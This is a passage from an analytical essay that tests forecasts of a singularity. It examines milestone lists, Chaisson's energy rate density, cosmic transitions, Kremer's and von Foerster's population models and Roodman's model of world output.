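A list with no historical content at all can produce the same fit. The first ten digits of pi are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5 and 3. Reading the first digit as billions of years ago, the second as hundreds of millions, and so on down to single years gives ten dates:

| Years ago | Gap to the next date, in years | Gap as a share of the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2.9 billion | 97% |
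| 100 million | 60 million | 60% |
| 40 million | 39 million | 98% |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 50% |
| 500,000 | 410,000 | 82% |
| 90,000 | 88,000 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |
| 600 | 550 | 92% |
| 50 | 47 | 94% |
| 3 | – | – |

A straight-line fit to the logarithms for the pi list, with the present as the end date, gives an exponent of 0.995 and an R² of 0.998, almost the same as Korotayev's figures for the real lists. The constant is only about 1.2, because the pi list has one date for each power of ten and Modis's list has about three.

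The wide range of dates keeps R² high here, as it does for Modis's list. Dates scattered evenly over ten powers of ten have a standard deviation of about 2.9 powers of ten, while an error of a factor of two is 0.3 powers of ten. The square of 0.3/2.9 is about 0.01, so R² would still be 0.99 if every gap were wrong by a factor of two. The axes are also not independent, because each gap is calculated from the same dates as the time left and can never be longer than it.

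The fit does, however, clearly rule out a constant milestone rate, which would appear as a flat line if a list had, for example, one entry every 400 million years. But it shows only that Modis and Panov spread their entries roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Real hyperbolic acceleration would lead an unbiased author to space entries this way, but an author using a logarithmic timeline could do the same even if there were no acceleration.

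### Henry Adams's limit of 1921

The lists from 1525 and 1906 were invented in modern times by people who knew what they wanted to show. Henry Adams, however, attempted such a forecast in earnest in "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his autobiography. He estimated that the world's coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. An ocean steamer of 1905 had 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. Both are ordinary exponential growth. For the eighteenth century, where his figures ran out, Adams assumed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years. He wrote that, at the rate of progress since 1800, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

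A date for the limit appears in a later essay, dated 1 January 1909, which his brother published in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams compared human thought to water, which passes abruptly from ice to liquid to steam. He proposed that the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before, and that the length of each phase is the square root of the previous length. The sequence is as follows:

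- The Religious Phase lasted 90,000 years, until 1600.
- The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, until 1900.
- The Electric Phase would last about 17 and a half years, until 1917.
- The Ethereal Phase would last about four years and bring thought to its limit in 1921.

Adams then considered ending the Mechanical Phase a century later, in 2000. The Electric Phase would then last 20 years and the Ethereal Phase about four and a half, which puts the limit in about 2025. Fisher and Severini's summary, "by or before the year 2025", covers both versions, but Adams's main calculation gave 1921, twelve years after he wrote the essay.

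The calculation is flawed whatever dates are chosen, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The square root of 300 years is 17.3 years when counted in years. But 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. The law also does not produce a mathematical singularity. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1, so later phases would each last a little over a year, and the series could continue forever. It stops in 1921 only because Adams had no phase to follow the Ethereal one.

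The essay is more useful as a test of the recency objection. Adams put his latest turning point in 1900, nine years before he was writing, and thought that a generation trained in electromagnetism and radioactivity might come to see it as the sharpest change of direction the human mind had ever made. By 2005, the event looked less important. Modern physics shares one of the 27 entries in Modis's list with the car and the aeroplane, and Panov's list has no milestone at that date. The recency objection predicts this, but a single author who took his formula from physics is weak evidence about the lists of past centuries. Adams came close to the objection himself. He imagined an ape looking back over evolution and remarked that to the ape, as to us, "the phase to which he belonged was the last and briefest".

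### What independent lists can rule out

Kurzweil's fifteen lists and the separate work of Modis and Panov guard against one author's peculiar taste, but not against a bias that all the authors share. Schmidhuber pointed out that the historians behind Kurzweil's chart are all contemporaries, so they look back from nearly the same date.

Suppose important events occur at a rate r and the lists include a share p of them. The rate of events in the lists is then r × p. If r is constant and p is inversely proportional to an event's age, the lists follow a hyperbola. If p is constant and r is inversely proportional to the time left before the end date, the lists follow almost the same hyperbola, except close to that date. A mixture of the two can also produce this curve. More lists from around 2000 would give a more accurate estimate of r × p, but would not separate r from p.

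Authors who never met, working from Russian and English textbooks with no source in common, can also use the same divisions of the past. Many of Panov's entries, as Korotayev reproduces them, mark the start of a standard period: the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, the Neogene and Quaternary periods, the Acheulean and Upper Palaeolithic stages of toolmaking, the Ancient World and the Middle Ages. Geologists and archaeologists had drawn those boundaries long before, with finer divisions where they had more evidence. By Panov's dates, the Palaeozoic lasted about 315 million years, the Mesozoic 169 million, and the Cenozoic has lasted 66 million so far.

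Defenders of the curve have two good replies. First, the boundaries between periods are partly facts of nature. The Mesozoic, for example, ended with the extinction of the dinosaurs. Second, forgetting may explain why the fifth century gets less space than the twentieth, but it can't explain the spacing of events that no one witnessed, such as the Cambrian explosion. The objection that the curve comes from how the lists are made therefore needs a mechanism that works over billions of years. The logarithmic timeline is one, if people who write universal histories generally think that way. The loss of older rocks and fossils is another, at least roughly. Neither has to produce an exponent of exactly 1, but the digits of pi show that even a rough approximation gets very close.

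Some of the acceleration is surely real. Even the 2006 blogger considered it obvious that technology has recently advanced faster than it did thousands of years ago. The *Special Present fallacy* post suggests, without testing the idea, that population growth may have driven most of the acceleration in the past two thousand years and that the choice of events added to it. The objection weakens the precise claims. The exponent, the R² and the end date in the 2020s all follow from roughly even spacing on a logarithmic scale, so they cannot show whether that spacing comes from history itself or from how authors chose the events.

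### Rules that would remove the bias

A researcher could settle part of the question by fitting the same curve to universal chronologies from 1700, 1800 and 1900 and comparing the end dates. The end date should stay near 2030 for all three if the acceleration is real and the authors were unbiased, but later chronologies should give later end dates if the authors' viewpoint produces the acceleration.

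Cutting a modern list short is no substitute for using a list written at an earlier date. If Modis's list stopped at the Renaissance, in 1461, the halving rule would put the end in 2362. If it stopped at the Industrial Revolution, in 1775, the end would be in 2089, and if it stopped in 1900, in 2025. None of these dates is close to the point where the list stops. This does not refute Kelly, because Modis chose the older entries from the viewpoint of 2000 and had already left out most of what mattered to people in 1461 or 1775. Both explanations predict that a shortened modern list will still point towards the modern era.

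A stricter rule would hold the level of detail constant. Panov can date the Cambrian explosion only to within 80 million years, so the rule would count any two events less than 80 million years apart as one. Twenty of Modis's 27 milestones, from the first primates to the internet, would merge into a single entry. The gaps between the remaining entries would still shrink, from 6 billion years to less than 100 million, which is some evidence of acceleration in the deep past. However, the shortened list contains only a handful of dates, and better fossils from the later periods could account for part of the trend. The list also can't support a forecast for 2029, because all human activity falls within one entry.

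The remaining option is to measure a quantity defined the same way at every date, instead of choosing events. One such quantity is the energy that flows through each kilogram of a star, a plant or a society.

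## Measuring complexity in physics and biology without a list of events

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses the term *energy rate density* for the energy flowing through a system per second per unit of its mass, measured in watts per kilogram. In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (2015), he proposes it as a measure of complexity because every organised system needs a flow of energy to survive. For example, a star collapses without fusion, and an animal dies without food.

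Total energy would not work as a measure of complexity, since a star has far more of it than a flower. The amount of genetic information would not work either. Humans have 3.2 billion base pairs of DNA, but wheat has about 17 billion and the lungfish about 133 billion. Bananas have about 37,000 genes, while humans have 22,300.

The Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so it produces 0.0002 watts per kilogram. An adult who weighs 65 kilograms and eats 2,800 kilocalories a day uses about 2 watts per kilogram, ten thousand times the Sun's rate. For the Milky Way, Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, divides the light of 30 billion Suns by the mass of 200 billion and gets 0.00003 watts per kilogram. Including dark matter, the unseen material that holds the galaxy together, lowers this to about 0.00001. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology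 to Human Society*, Chaisson (2014) adds figures for societies and machines.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way, with dark matter | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 0.1–1 |
| Animals, from fish to birds | 0.5–10 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 20 |
| Hunter-gatherer society | 4 |
| Early farming society | 10 |
| World society today | 50 |
| Society in developed countries | 200 |
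| Laptop | 28 |
| Car | nearly 100 |
| Jet aircraft | 1,000–3,000 |

Chaisson plots such values against the date at which each kind of system appeared. The curve climbs for about 14 billion years, slowly for physical systems, faster for biological ones and fastest for human culture. It keeps steepening on a semi-log plot, so the rise is faster than exponential, although Chaisson describes it as roughly exponential.

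Acceleration therefore also appears with this method, at least on this graph. The values come from physical measurements and do not depend on anyone's opinion of what was important. But someone still has to choose the systems, and Chaisson chooses those on the path from the Big Bang to humankind.

### Flattening curves and the technological singularity

The rise often slows within a given kind of system. The Milky Way's value has increased about tenfold in 12 billion years and is now rising only slightly. Chaisson thinks that engines, aircraft and perhaps society as a whole are already levelling off, and that the main curve is probably the sum of countless S-curves.

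That leaves the future of the main curve open. In *Internalizing Null Extraterrestrial "Signals"* (2014), an essay on the failure to detect alien civilisations, Chaisson sees no scientific reason for the overall rise in complexity to stop. If one system levels off, he expects another to take over, perhaps a combination of people and machines. But he also suggests that civilisations may be rare because most cannot manage their growing use of energy, and he concedes that complexity may have limits.

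Chaisson thinks a technological singularity is real and approaching, but finds "no evidence for an event of singular import" in the data. In his view, the singularity would be one of many transitions, no more fundamental than the origin of life or of language. People and machines might then coexist, as plants and animals do.

This conclusion rests partly on a log-log plot of human societies and machines, on which each group lies near a straight line. Chaisson interprets the lines as exponential growth, but if the plot measures time back from the present, a straight line is a hyperbola. The figures for societies are 2 watts per kilogram three million years ago, 4 at 300,000 years, 10 at 10,000 years and 30 at 200 years, so they roughly double with each tenfold decrease in the time remaining. This hyperbola has a mathematical singularity at its end date, but nobody would notice it until the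 last moment, because one year earlier the hyperbola reaches only about 130 watts per kilogram, less than developed countries already use.

### Laptops, candles and exploding stars

By this measure, a laptop is more complex than a human brain, and an airliner is about fifty times more complex. Chaisson accepts both results and says that energy rate density measures complexity, not intelligence. This is consistent, but it makes the curve much less useful for forecasting an intelligence explosion, which depends on which problems machines can solve.

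Computers show how much energy rate density misses as a measure of complexity. Chaisson gives 32 watts per kilogram for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s, 20 for a desktop computer of 1990, 28 for a later laptop and about 30 for an iPhone 4. The figure hardly changed from the Cray-1 to the phone, yet over the first two decades or so of that period, the number of transistors on a typical personal computer's chip grew more than a thousandfold. Even from ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, to Titan, a leading supercomputer of the early 2010s, energy rate density rose only about eightfold. Chaisson nevertheless suggests that its rise parallels the growth in transistors and may even explain it.

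Some violent objects in space also score highly. In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal (2013) estimated a theoretical maximum of about 6.5 watts per kilogram for pairs of stars in which one draws gas from the other, three times the human body's figure. Exploding stars exceed 100 watts per kilogram. Chaisson replied to Vidal that he accepted the high values for the pairs, but that such systems are unstable and destructive. Vidal, who speculates that some of the pairs may be alive, answered that certain ones erupt repeatedly without being destroyed.

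The difficulty is plainer with a candle, which Vidal discusses as something that takes in fuel and gives off waste without being alive. A candle that weighs 100 grams and gives off 80 watts of heat has an energy rate density of 800 watts per kilogram, forty times that of a brain. Chaisson could exclude flames and explosions because they lack organised structure, but he would then need a separate measure of organisation, and energy rate density was meant to be that measure.

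The result also depends on which mass is counted. World society's figure of 50 comes from dividing 19 trillion watts by the mass of 7.3 billion people, at about 52 kilograms each. Most of that energy runs engines, factories and buildings, whose mass the calculation leaves out. If they weighed ten tonnes per person, including them would lower the figure to about 0.3, within the range for plants.

### A line through different systems

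The main curve connects the newest and most energetic kind of system at each date, so even with perfect measurements it would not show any one system growing. Chaisson says that galaxies do not turn into stars, and that simple life-forms do not change directly into advanced ones. Conditions first favoured the formation of galaxies, later stars and planets, and later still complex species.

A chart of the fastest way to travel would have the same form. It would rise ever more steeply from walking through the horse and the train to the jet, although nobody walks any faster than before. Such a chart can be informative if each method competes with the last. Buyers switched from vacuum tubes to transistors, which did the same job, and this justifies drawing one line through Kurzweil's successive computing technologies. The same reasoning does not justify a line from the Sun to plants, because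 plants live on the Sun's light and did not replace it.

The growth equation used earlier in the argument also requires that the size of a thing determine how fast it grows. Chaisson's figures contradict this. Between the first fish and the first birds, the energy rate density of animals rose from 0.5 to 10, doubling every 60 to 90 million years. Farming societies started at 10 and took about 10,000 years to reach today's 50, doubling about every 4,300 years. Machines also started at about 10, in the Industrial Revolution, and reached 3,000 in 150 years, doubling every 18 years. Birds, early farmers and early engines had about the same energy rate density, but their growth rates differed by a factor of millions, so some other variable must determine how fast it grows.

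### The slowdown after the Big Bang

Change in the early universe slowed down instead of accelerating. In a 2023 talk, Korotayev listed the transitions by which new levels of complexity appeared after the Big Bang. His list includes many stages in the physics of particles and radiation and ends with the stars.

| Transition | Time after the Big Bang |
|---|---|
| End of the Planck epoch, the earliest in the list | 10⁻⁴³ seconds |
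| Start of inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion | 10⁻³⁶ seconds |
| Start of the electroweak epoch | 10⁻³² seconds |
| Start of the quark epoch | 10⁻¹² seconds |
| Quarks begin to form protons and neutrons | 10⁻⁵ seconds |
| Start of the lepton epoch, named after light particles such as electrons | 1 second |
| Nuclei of the light elements begin to form | 10 seconds |
| Start of the photon epoch, dominated by radiation | 1,000 seconds |
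| Nuclei and electrons begin to form atoms | 18,000 years |
| Start of the dark ages, before there were stars | 370,000 years |
| First stars | 150 million years |
| Second generation of stars | 1 billion years |
| Third generation of stars becomes predominant | 9.2 billion years |

Six of the thirteen transitions happened within the first second or at its end, while the last took 8.2 billion years to arrive. Korotayev fitted the equation

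y = 0.549 / x^0.998

where x is the number of years since the Big Bang and y is the number of transitions per year. The equation mirrors Korotayev's hyperbola for milestones on Earth, but time runs away from the singularity instead of towards it, so transitions become rarer. Its R² is 0.999996.

The published version of the analysis concedes that this fit "seems too good" and follows from the way it defines the rate. Korotayev assigns each phase's rate to the phase's midpoint. If a phase ends at time T and began far earlier, its length is almost T and its midpoint is about T/2. The rate, 1/T, is therefore about 0.5 divided by the midpoint, whatever happened in between. The fitted 0.549 is close to the 0.5 that any list with steps this large would give. Korotayev left out two transitions that brought no clear gain in complexity and reports that including them hardly changes the result, as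 one would expect. When the article instead plots the events in order and fits a curve in which each comes a fixed multiple later than the one before, R² drops to 0.97.

The slowdown itself is better supported than the equation. Quarks could bind into protons, and nuclei could hold electrons, only once the universe had cooled enough. While radiation dominated, the universe's temperature was inversely proportional to the square root of its age, so each halving took four times as long as the last. Cooling later followed a somewhat different rule but kept slowing down. New structures that needed lower temperatures therefore appeared at longer and longer intervals.

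Chaisson's rising curve doesn't contradict this, because it shows the energy rate density that each kind of system reached, while Korotayev counts how often new kinds of structure appeared. The curve also begins with galaxies, so it misses the first few minutes, when new kinds of structure appeared most often. Korotayev's count matters more for the premise that change has accelerated throughout the history of the universe, because that premise concerns the pace of change. That pace fell for about nine billion years. Any acceleration began with life, and the evidence for it comes from one planet.

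### Coffee and cream

Complexity can also rise and then fall without any change in the laws that govern it. In a closed system, which exchanges nothing with its surroundings, disorder, or entropy, tends to increase, but complexity can peak partway through. A cup of coffee with a layer of cream on top is easy to describe, and so is the cup once the two have mixed completely. It is hardest to describe in between, when tendrils of cream reach into the coffee.

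Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, tested this intuition with a computer simulation. They filled the top half of a square grid with cream particles and the bottom half with coffee particles. At each step, the program swapped one cream particle with a neighbouring coffee particle. To estimate entropy, they compressed a picture of the whole grid and measured the file size. To estimate complexity, they removed random detail from the picture before compressing it, by averaging nearby cells and sorting the results into three shades.

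The entropy estimate kept rising, while the complexity estimate rose and then fell. The height of the complexity peak was roughly proportional to the length of the grid's side, and the time taken to reach it was roughly proportional to the number of particles.

Some of this apparent complexity came from the method. At the boundaries between shades in the blurred picture, tiny fluctuations switched cells from one shade to the other, which enlarged the file. Aaronson and colleagues therefore used seven shades and smoothed out small differences within each row. The peak survived in the original model but largely disappeared in a second version, in which cream particles moved independently and could share a cell. They also proved that complexity stays low in the second version, because a short formula predicts the shade of every row. They have no such proof that the original model becomes complex,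 because compression gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

A newer version of the model gives the same rise and fall. In *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, Ruijgrok (2026) reduced the cup to one dimension and used the standard diffusion equation. Ruijgrok measured complexity as the number of flat steps needed to approximate the cream's distribution to a given accuracy, scaled by the size of the error. This measure started at zero, rose quickly and fell back towards zero. In a matching simulation with 12 shades, a compressed description needed two entries at the start, 12 at the peak and one at the end. However, the two studies measure different things, because a smooth gradient from white to black is complex by Ruijgrok's measure but simple in the proof by Aaronson and colleagues.

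Aaronson and colleagues see the same pattern in the universe, which began as a smooth, hot plasma, now contains galaxies and planets, and should end as thinly scattered particles in about 10¹⁰⁰ years. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) applies the idea to human society. But the cup can't be used to date a peak on Earth, because nothing in it copies itself or learns, and because Earth is not a closed system, since it constantly receives sunlight and loses heat. The model does show that complexity need not keep rising just because it has risen so far.

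### Whether one process drives the whole curve

Chaisson suspects that energy drives the entire rise through a general law, under which systems that use an optimal amount of energy survive and the rest disappear. But it is hard to say what counts as optimal before seeing which systems survive. Unless the range is fixed in advance, the law would fit any outcome.

The known mechanisms have little in common. Gravity pulls gas together until a star ignites. Natural selection works through inherited variation, so a useful mutation can spread only as fast as its carriers reproduce. Chaisson calls cultural change mostly Lamarckian, meaning that people pass on skills they acquired during their lives. A new way to make fire can reach a whole band within days, without waiting for a new generation.

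The trends described by Korotayev's two equations also have different causes. Cosmic change slowed because the expanding universe cooled, a cause external to the structures growing within it. Korotayev attributes the acceleration on Earth to feedback within life and society, in which a more complex system needs less time to make its next advance. The rate of change depends on energy differently in the two cases. In the cosmic case, it is proportional to the square of the radiation's energy, so a fourfold fall in energy cuts the rate to a sixteenth. In a fit to modern estimates of world energy production, it is proportional to the square root of production, so a fourfold rise in production doubles the rate.

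Korotayev asks why such different mechanisms produce such similar curves. Much of the similarity could come from the method, since even the digits of pi gave an exponent close to 1.

We could predict one stage from the previous one only if all stages shared a quantity whose level determined its own growth rate, by the same rule and with the same constants. A forecaster who knew only the history of life before humans could then calculate how fast farming and industry would develop. The rule would also have to specify when a new process takes over and how much of the old process's speed carries over to it.

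Stored information, which Kurzweil emphasises, is the best candidate for measuring complexity in both life and culture. Stars have no real counterpart to DNA or teaching. Dead stars enrich the gas from which new ones form, but they pass on no tested design. Even in life and culture, information accumulates at very different rates, because a genetic improvement needs many generations to spread, while an idea may need only an afternoon. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how fast human society will grow from records of human society, not from four billion years of evolution.

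## Population, output and the feedback between people and ideas

Economists have a worked-out mechanism for only one part of the long acceleration, population growth. More people come up with more ideas. Better ideas about farming and toolmaking let the same land feed more people, and the larger population then comes up with ideas even faster.

The loop depends on ideas being what economists call non-rival. Any number of farmers can use the same method of ploughing at once, though they can't all plough the same strip of land. Roodman quotes Thomas Jefferson, who compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another, which doesn't dim the first. If people had to divide ideas as they divide land, a population with twice as many inventors would be no better off per person.

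The economist Michael Kremer built the loop into a mathematical model in 1993 and tested it on estimates of world population going back a million years. In its simplest form, the model has three assumptions:

1. Output is A·N^α, where A is the level of technology and N is population. The exponent α is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before.
2. Income per person stays at subsistence level. Any surplus feeds more children until population has caught up, as Thomas Malthus argued.
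3. Everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, so the growth rate of technology is g·N, where g is a constant.

Income per person is output divided by N, or A·N^(α−1). For this to stay constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, which gives

growth rate of N = g·N / (1 − α)

If α is two thirds, for example, a 1 per cent improvement in technology feeds about 3 per cent more people. Growth is hyperbolic, with a growth exponent B of 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

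The result can hold even if ideas get harder to find. If progress slows as technology advances, so that the growth rate of technology is g·N/A^θ, B falls to 1 − θ(1 − α). With α at two thirds and θ at 1, B is still two thirds. B falls to zero, and growth becomes exponential, only when θ reaches 3. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.03 in one version of the model and 1.22 in another.

Kremer also looked for the feedback loop in regions that had lost contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. According to the model, the regions with the most people should have advanced fastest. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and finally Tasmania. But four regions are a small sample, and they differed in the plants and animals that people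 could domesticate.

The population figures are not fully independent of the theory. Scholars estimated them partly by working out how many people each form of agriculture could support, so the figures already assume that better technology supports more people, which is half of the feedback loop. Roodman adds that scholars compiling long population series have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Their estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but because of this copying, the agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

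### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, arrived at the same kind of curve three decades before Kremer, without a model of the economy. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, which produces an S-curve and fits fruit flies in milk bottles well. Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that crowding might instead speed growth in a species that can communicate. People can form coalitions until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better.

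They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent. An exponent of 0.99 here means that B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, close to the value in Kremer's simplest model.

The date 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. Its margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the estimate was too imprecise to identify a day. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the date was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

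Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that earlier observers could have predicted roughly the same date from the evidence available in their own time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The article doesn't show these calculations. If they are right, the end date did not simply move with the observer, contrary to Kelly's view that such dates always do. The errors are roughly a seventh to a quarter of the time left in each case, so a forecast made in 1960 could have been expected to miss by about ten years.

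Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that technology would keep feeding everyone, as it had for a hundred generations, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death instead of starving. On the day before the end date, their equation gives one person for every two square metres of land. They did not expect this to happen, and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, therefore objects to judging the article as a failed forecast. That objection is fair to von Foerster and his colleagues, but anyone who extrapolates a fitted hyperbola still needs to know how well this one matched later population.

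### How population left the curve

Later writers often round the equation to 215,000 million/(2027 − t). The table compares both versions with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Equation of 1960 | Rounded version | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 1,650 | 8.3 |

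The original equation's predictions were too low for its first three decades. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", listed in his *Papers on World Population*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, halfway to doomsday. In 1960, population was already 7 per cent below the figure given by the rounded version. By 2020 the choice of version makes little difference, because both are too high by a factor of more than three.

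Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and had halved by 2020. The equation predicted only 1.7 per cent for 1968, so the population was then growing faster than predicted, and its lead over the predicted total took a quarter of a century to disappear.

Falling birth rates caused the turn. Women worldwide had an average of 5 children in the early 1950s and 2.5 by the late 2010s. One leading explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. More people still produced more ideas, and more ideas still raised output, but extra output no longer led to more people. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had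 called for a cut of this size, but most of it happened without the "peoplo-stat" they proposed.

Even if parents had kept having as many children as they could feed, the curve would have failed before 2026. Few countries have ever sustained population growth of 4 per cent a year, and for the curve to hold, the whole world would have had to exceed that rate from about 2002.

In Slate Star Codex's *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander plots how long the world economy took to double at each point in history. The doubling times shrink along a roughly straight line that points to the early twenty-first century, but they stop shrinking in about 1960. In his view, the singularity "got cancelled" because economic growth accelerated only as long as population growth did. After the Industrial Revolution, machines did some of the work that more people would have done, but "tractors can't invent things".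 He argues that societies used to turn wealth into food, food into people and people into discoveries, and that they now have no equally reliable way of turning money into researchers, unless AI provides one.

Alexander labels the essay very speculative, and some of its details are wrong. He gives 1960 as the last year in which the doomsday equation held, but the original version held for more than thirty years after that. He also describes growth since 1960 as a flat 2 per cent a year, which is close to the growth of income per person in rich countries but well below that of the world economy. These errors do not undermine the main argument, which is that if population drove the acceleration, the slowdown in population growth removes the reason to extend the curve. The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the number of researchers depends on the number of people. Alexander notes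 that a growing share of people now work in research, and that share can keep rising for some time after population stops growing.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. In his analysis, population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years. It then sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with an end date of 2030. Since 2000 it has fallen below the hyperbola, so Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak:

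N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

C is a constant. The 32 hardly matters long before 2030, so the curve at that stage is a hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator well above zero, so population levels off and then declines.

A population peak in 2030 looks too early. The formula correctly gives population growth of about 1 per cent in 2019, but it gives less than 0.4 per cent in 2026, about half the United Nations' estimates for the mid-2020s. Bradshaw (2026) fits a different curve to recent decades and gets a peak of about 12 billion people between 2067 and 2076.

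Yakovenko dates the start of hyperbolic growth to 1700 and attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He finds that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. If he is right, hyperbolic growth began only three centuries ago and may have depended on a fuel supply that feedback between people and ideas cannot guarantee. But this evidence does not show whether fuel or ideas drove the growth, because people needed the steam engine before they could use coal on that scale. Population estimates for the ancient world are uncertain by 75 per cent or more, so it is also hard to establish which curve earlier growth followed.

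Yakovenko organised the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, a two-day event in Vienna for the predicted end date. Its programme compared von Foerster's prediction with the actual population and listed "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time" as a topic. It treated the coming population peak as the problem to prepare for.

### Roodman's model of world output

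World output might keep accelerating even when population does not, because a richer society can spend more on education and research without having more children. Roodman therefore thinks output indicates the capacity to innovate better than population does. His model of gross world product (GWP) dates from June 2020. He posted the technical paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but its data end in 2019.

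The model adds two terms to the growth equation introduced earlier. Put informally, it is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y is GWP and δ is a constant that allows for decay, such as skills that people forget. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. They strike at every instant, and their effects carry forward. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because a smaller economy innovates less. An early invention has the opposite effect. Roodman chose a form for the shocks that gives the equation an exact solution, and warns that this may misstate how random history has been.

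The series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a GWP of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Angus Maddison, an economic historian, estimated income per person for the year 1 and a number of later dates, and Roodman filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose in proportion to population on a logarithmic scale. For most of its length, the series is therefore population multiplied by a nearly constant income, so it adds little to the evidence from population data for a loop between output and ideas.

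Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is eleven standard errors above zero, the value that would give exponential growth. Starting from GWP in 2019, half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. In the model, the probability that GWP never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. It is so small because the equation makes growth accelerate strongly once the economy is large. This probability assumes that the equation is correct, so it cannot be used as the probability that the real economy will fail to explode.

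In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, chance has much more influence. One history reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, others have not done so by 5000 CE, and the median date is 1527.

Changes to the data move the median date only moderately. When Roodman scaled the ancient figures up or down by the full extent of their uncertainty, it moved to 2043 or 2050. Using annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950, or starting a million years ago, gave dates between 2041 and 2060. However, the million-year version also implies that humanity's distant ancestors had a 98 per cent chance of never taking off. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because ideas could spread far more easily once people had language.

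The choice of the last year of data matters more. With data up to 2000, the median date for reaching infinity was 2031, 31 years away. Extending the data to 2019 moved it to 2047, still 28 years away.

Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted each value in the record from the earlier data. He fitted it to the data up to a given date, ran it forward 10,000 times and compared the next actual value with the simulations. GWP in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four values since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered at random. The run of high values suggests that the Industrial Revolution broke with the earlier trend, as Robin Hanson's rival model of separate growth modes assumes. The run of low values suggests that growth has since failed to accelerate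 as Roodman's model predicted.

The model does even worse when it is fitted to income per person, because its median simulation then reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. When it is fitted to population alone, the median date for reaching infinity is 2175, because the fit reflects the fall in birth rates.

### From a 19-year doubling to 2060

A reader can check the date without any simulation. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes 2^(−0.55), or 0.68, times as long as the last:

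| Doubling | Length in years | Ends in |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 19 | 2019 |
| Next | 13.0 | 2032 |
| Second | 8.9 | 2041 |
| Third | 6.1 | 2047 |
| Fourth | 4.1 | 2051 |
| All later doublings | 8.9 in total | 2060 |

The sum of all the doublings after 2019 is 41 years, so infinity falls in about 2060, not 2047.

The 13-year gap arises because the economy has been growing more slowly than the fitted curve. For output to reach infinity in 2047, the last doubling before 2019 would have taken 13 years and the next would have to take 9. The last doubling actually took 19 years. Roodman's estimate uses the whole series since 10,000 BCE, in which the last two decades have little weight, and it implies that growth will return to the long-run pattern. The simple calculation starts from the recent slow growth. Both depend on the acceleration resuming.

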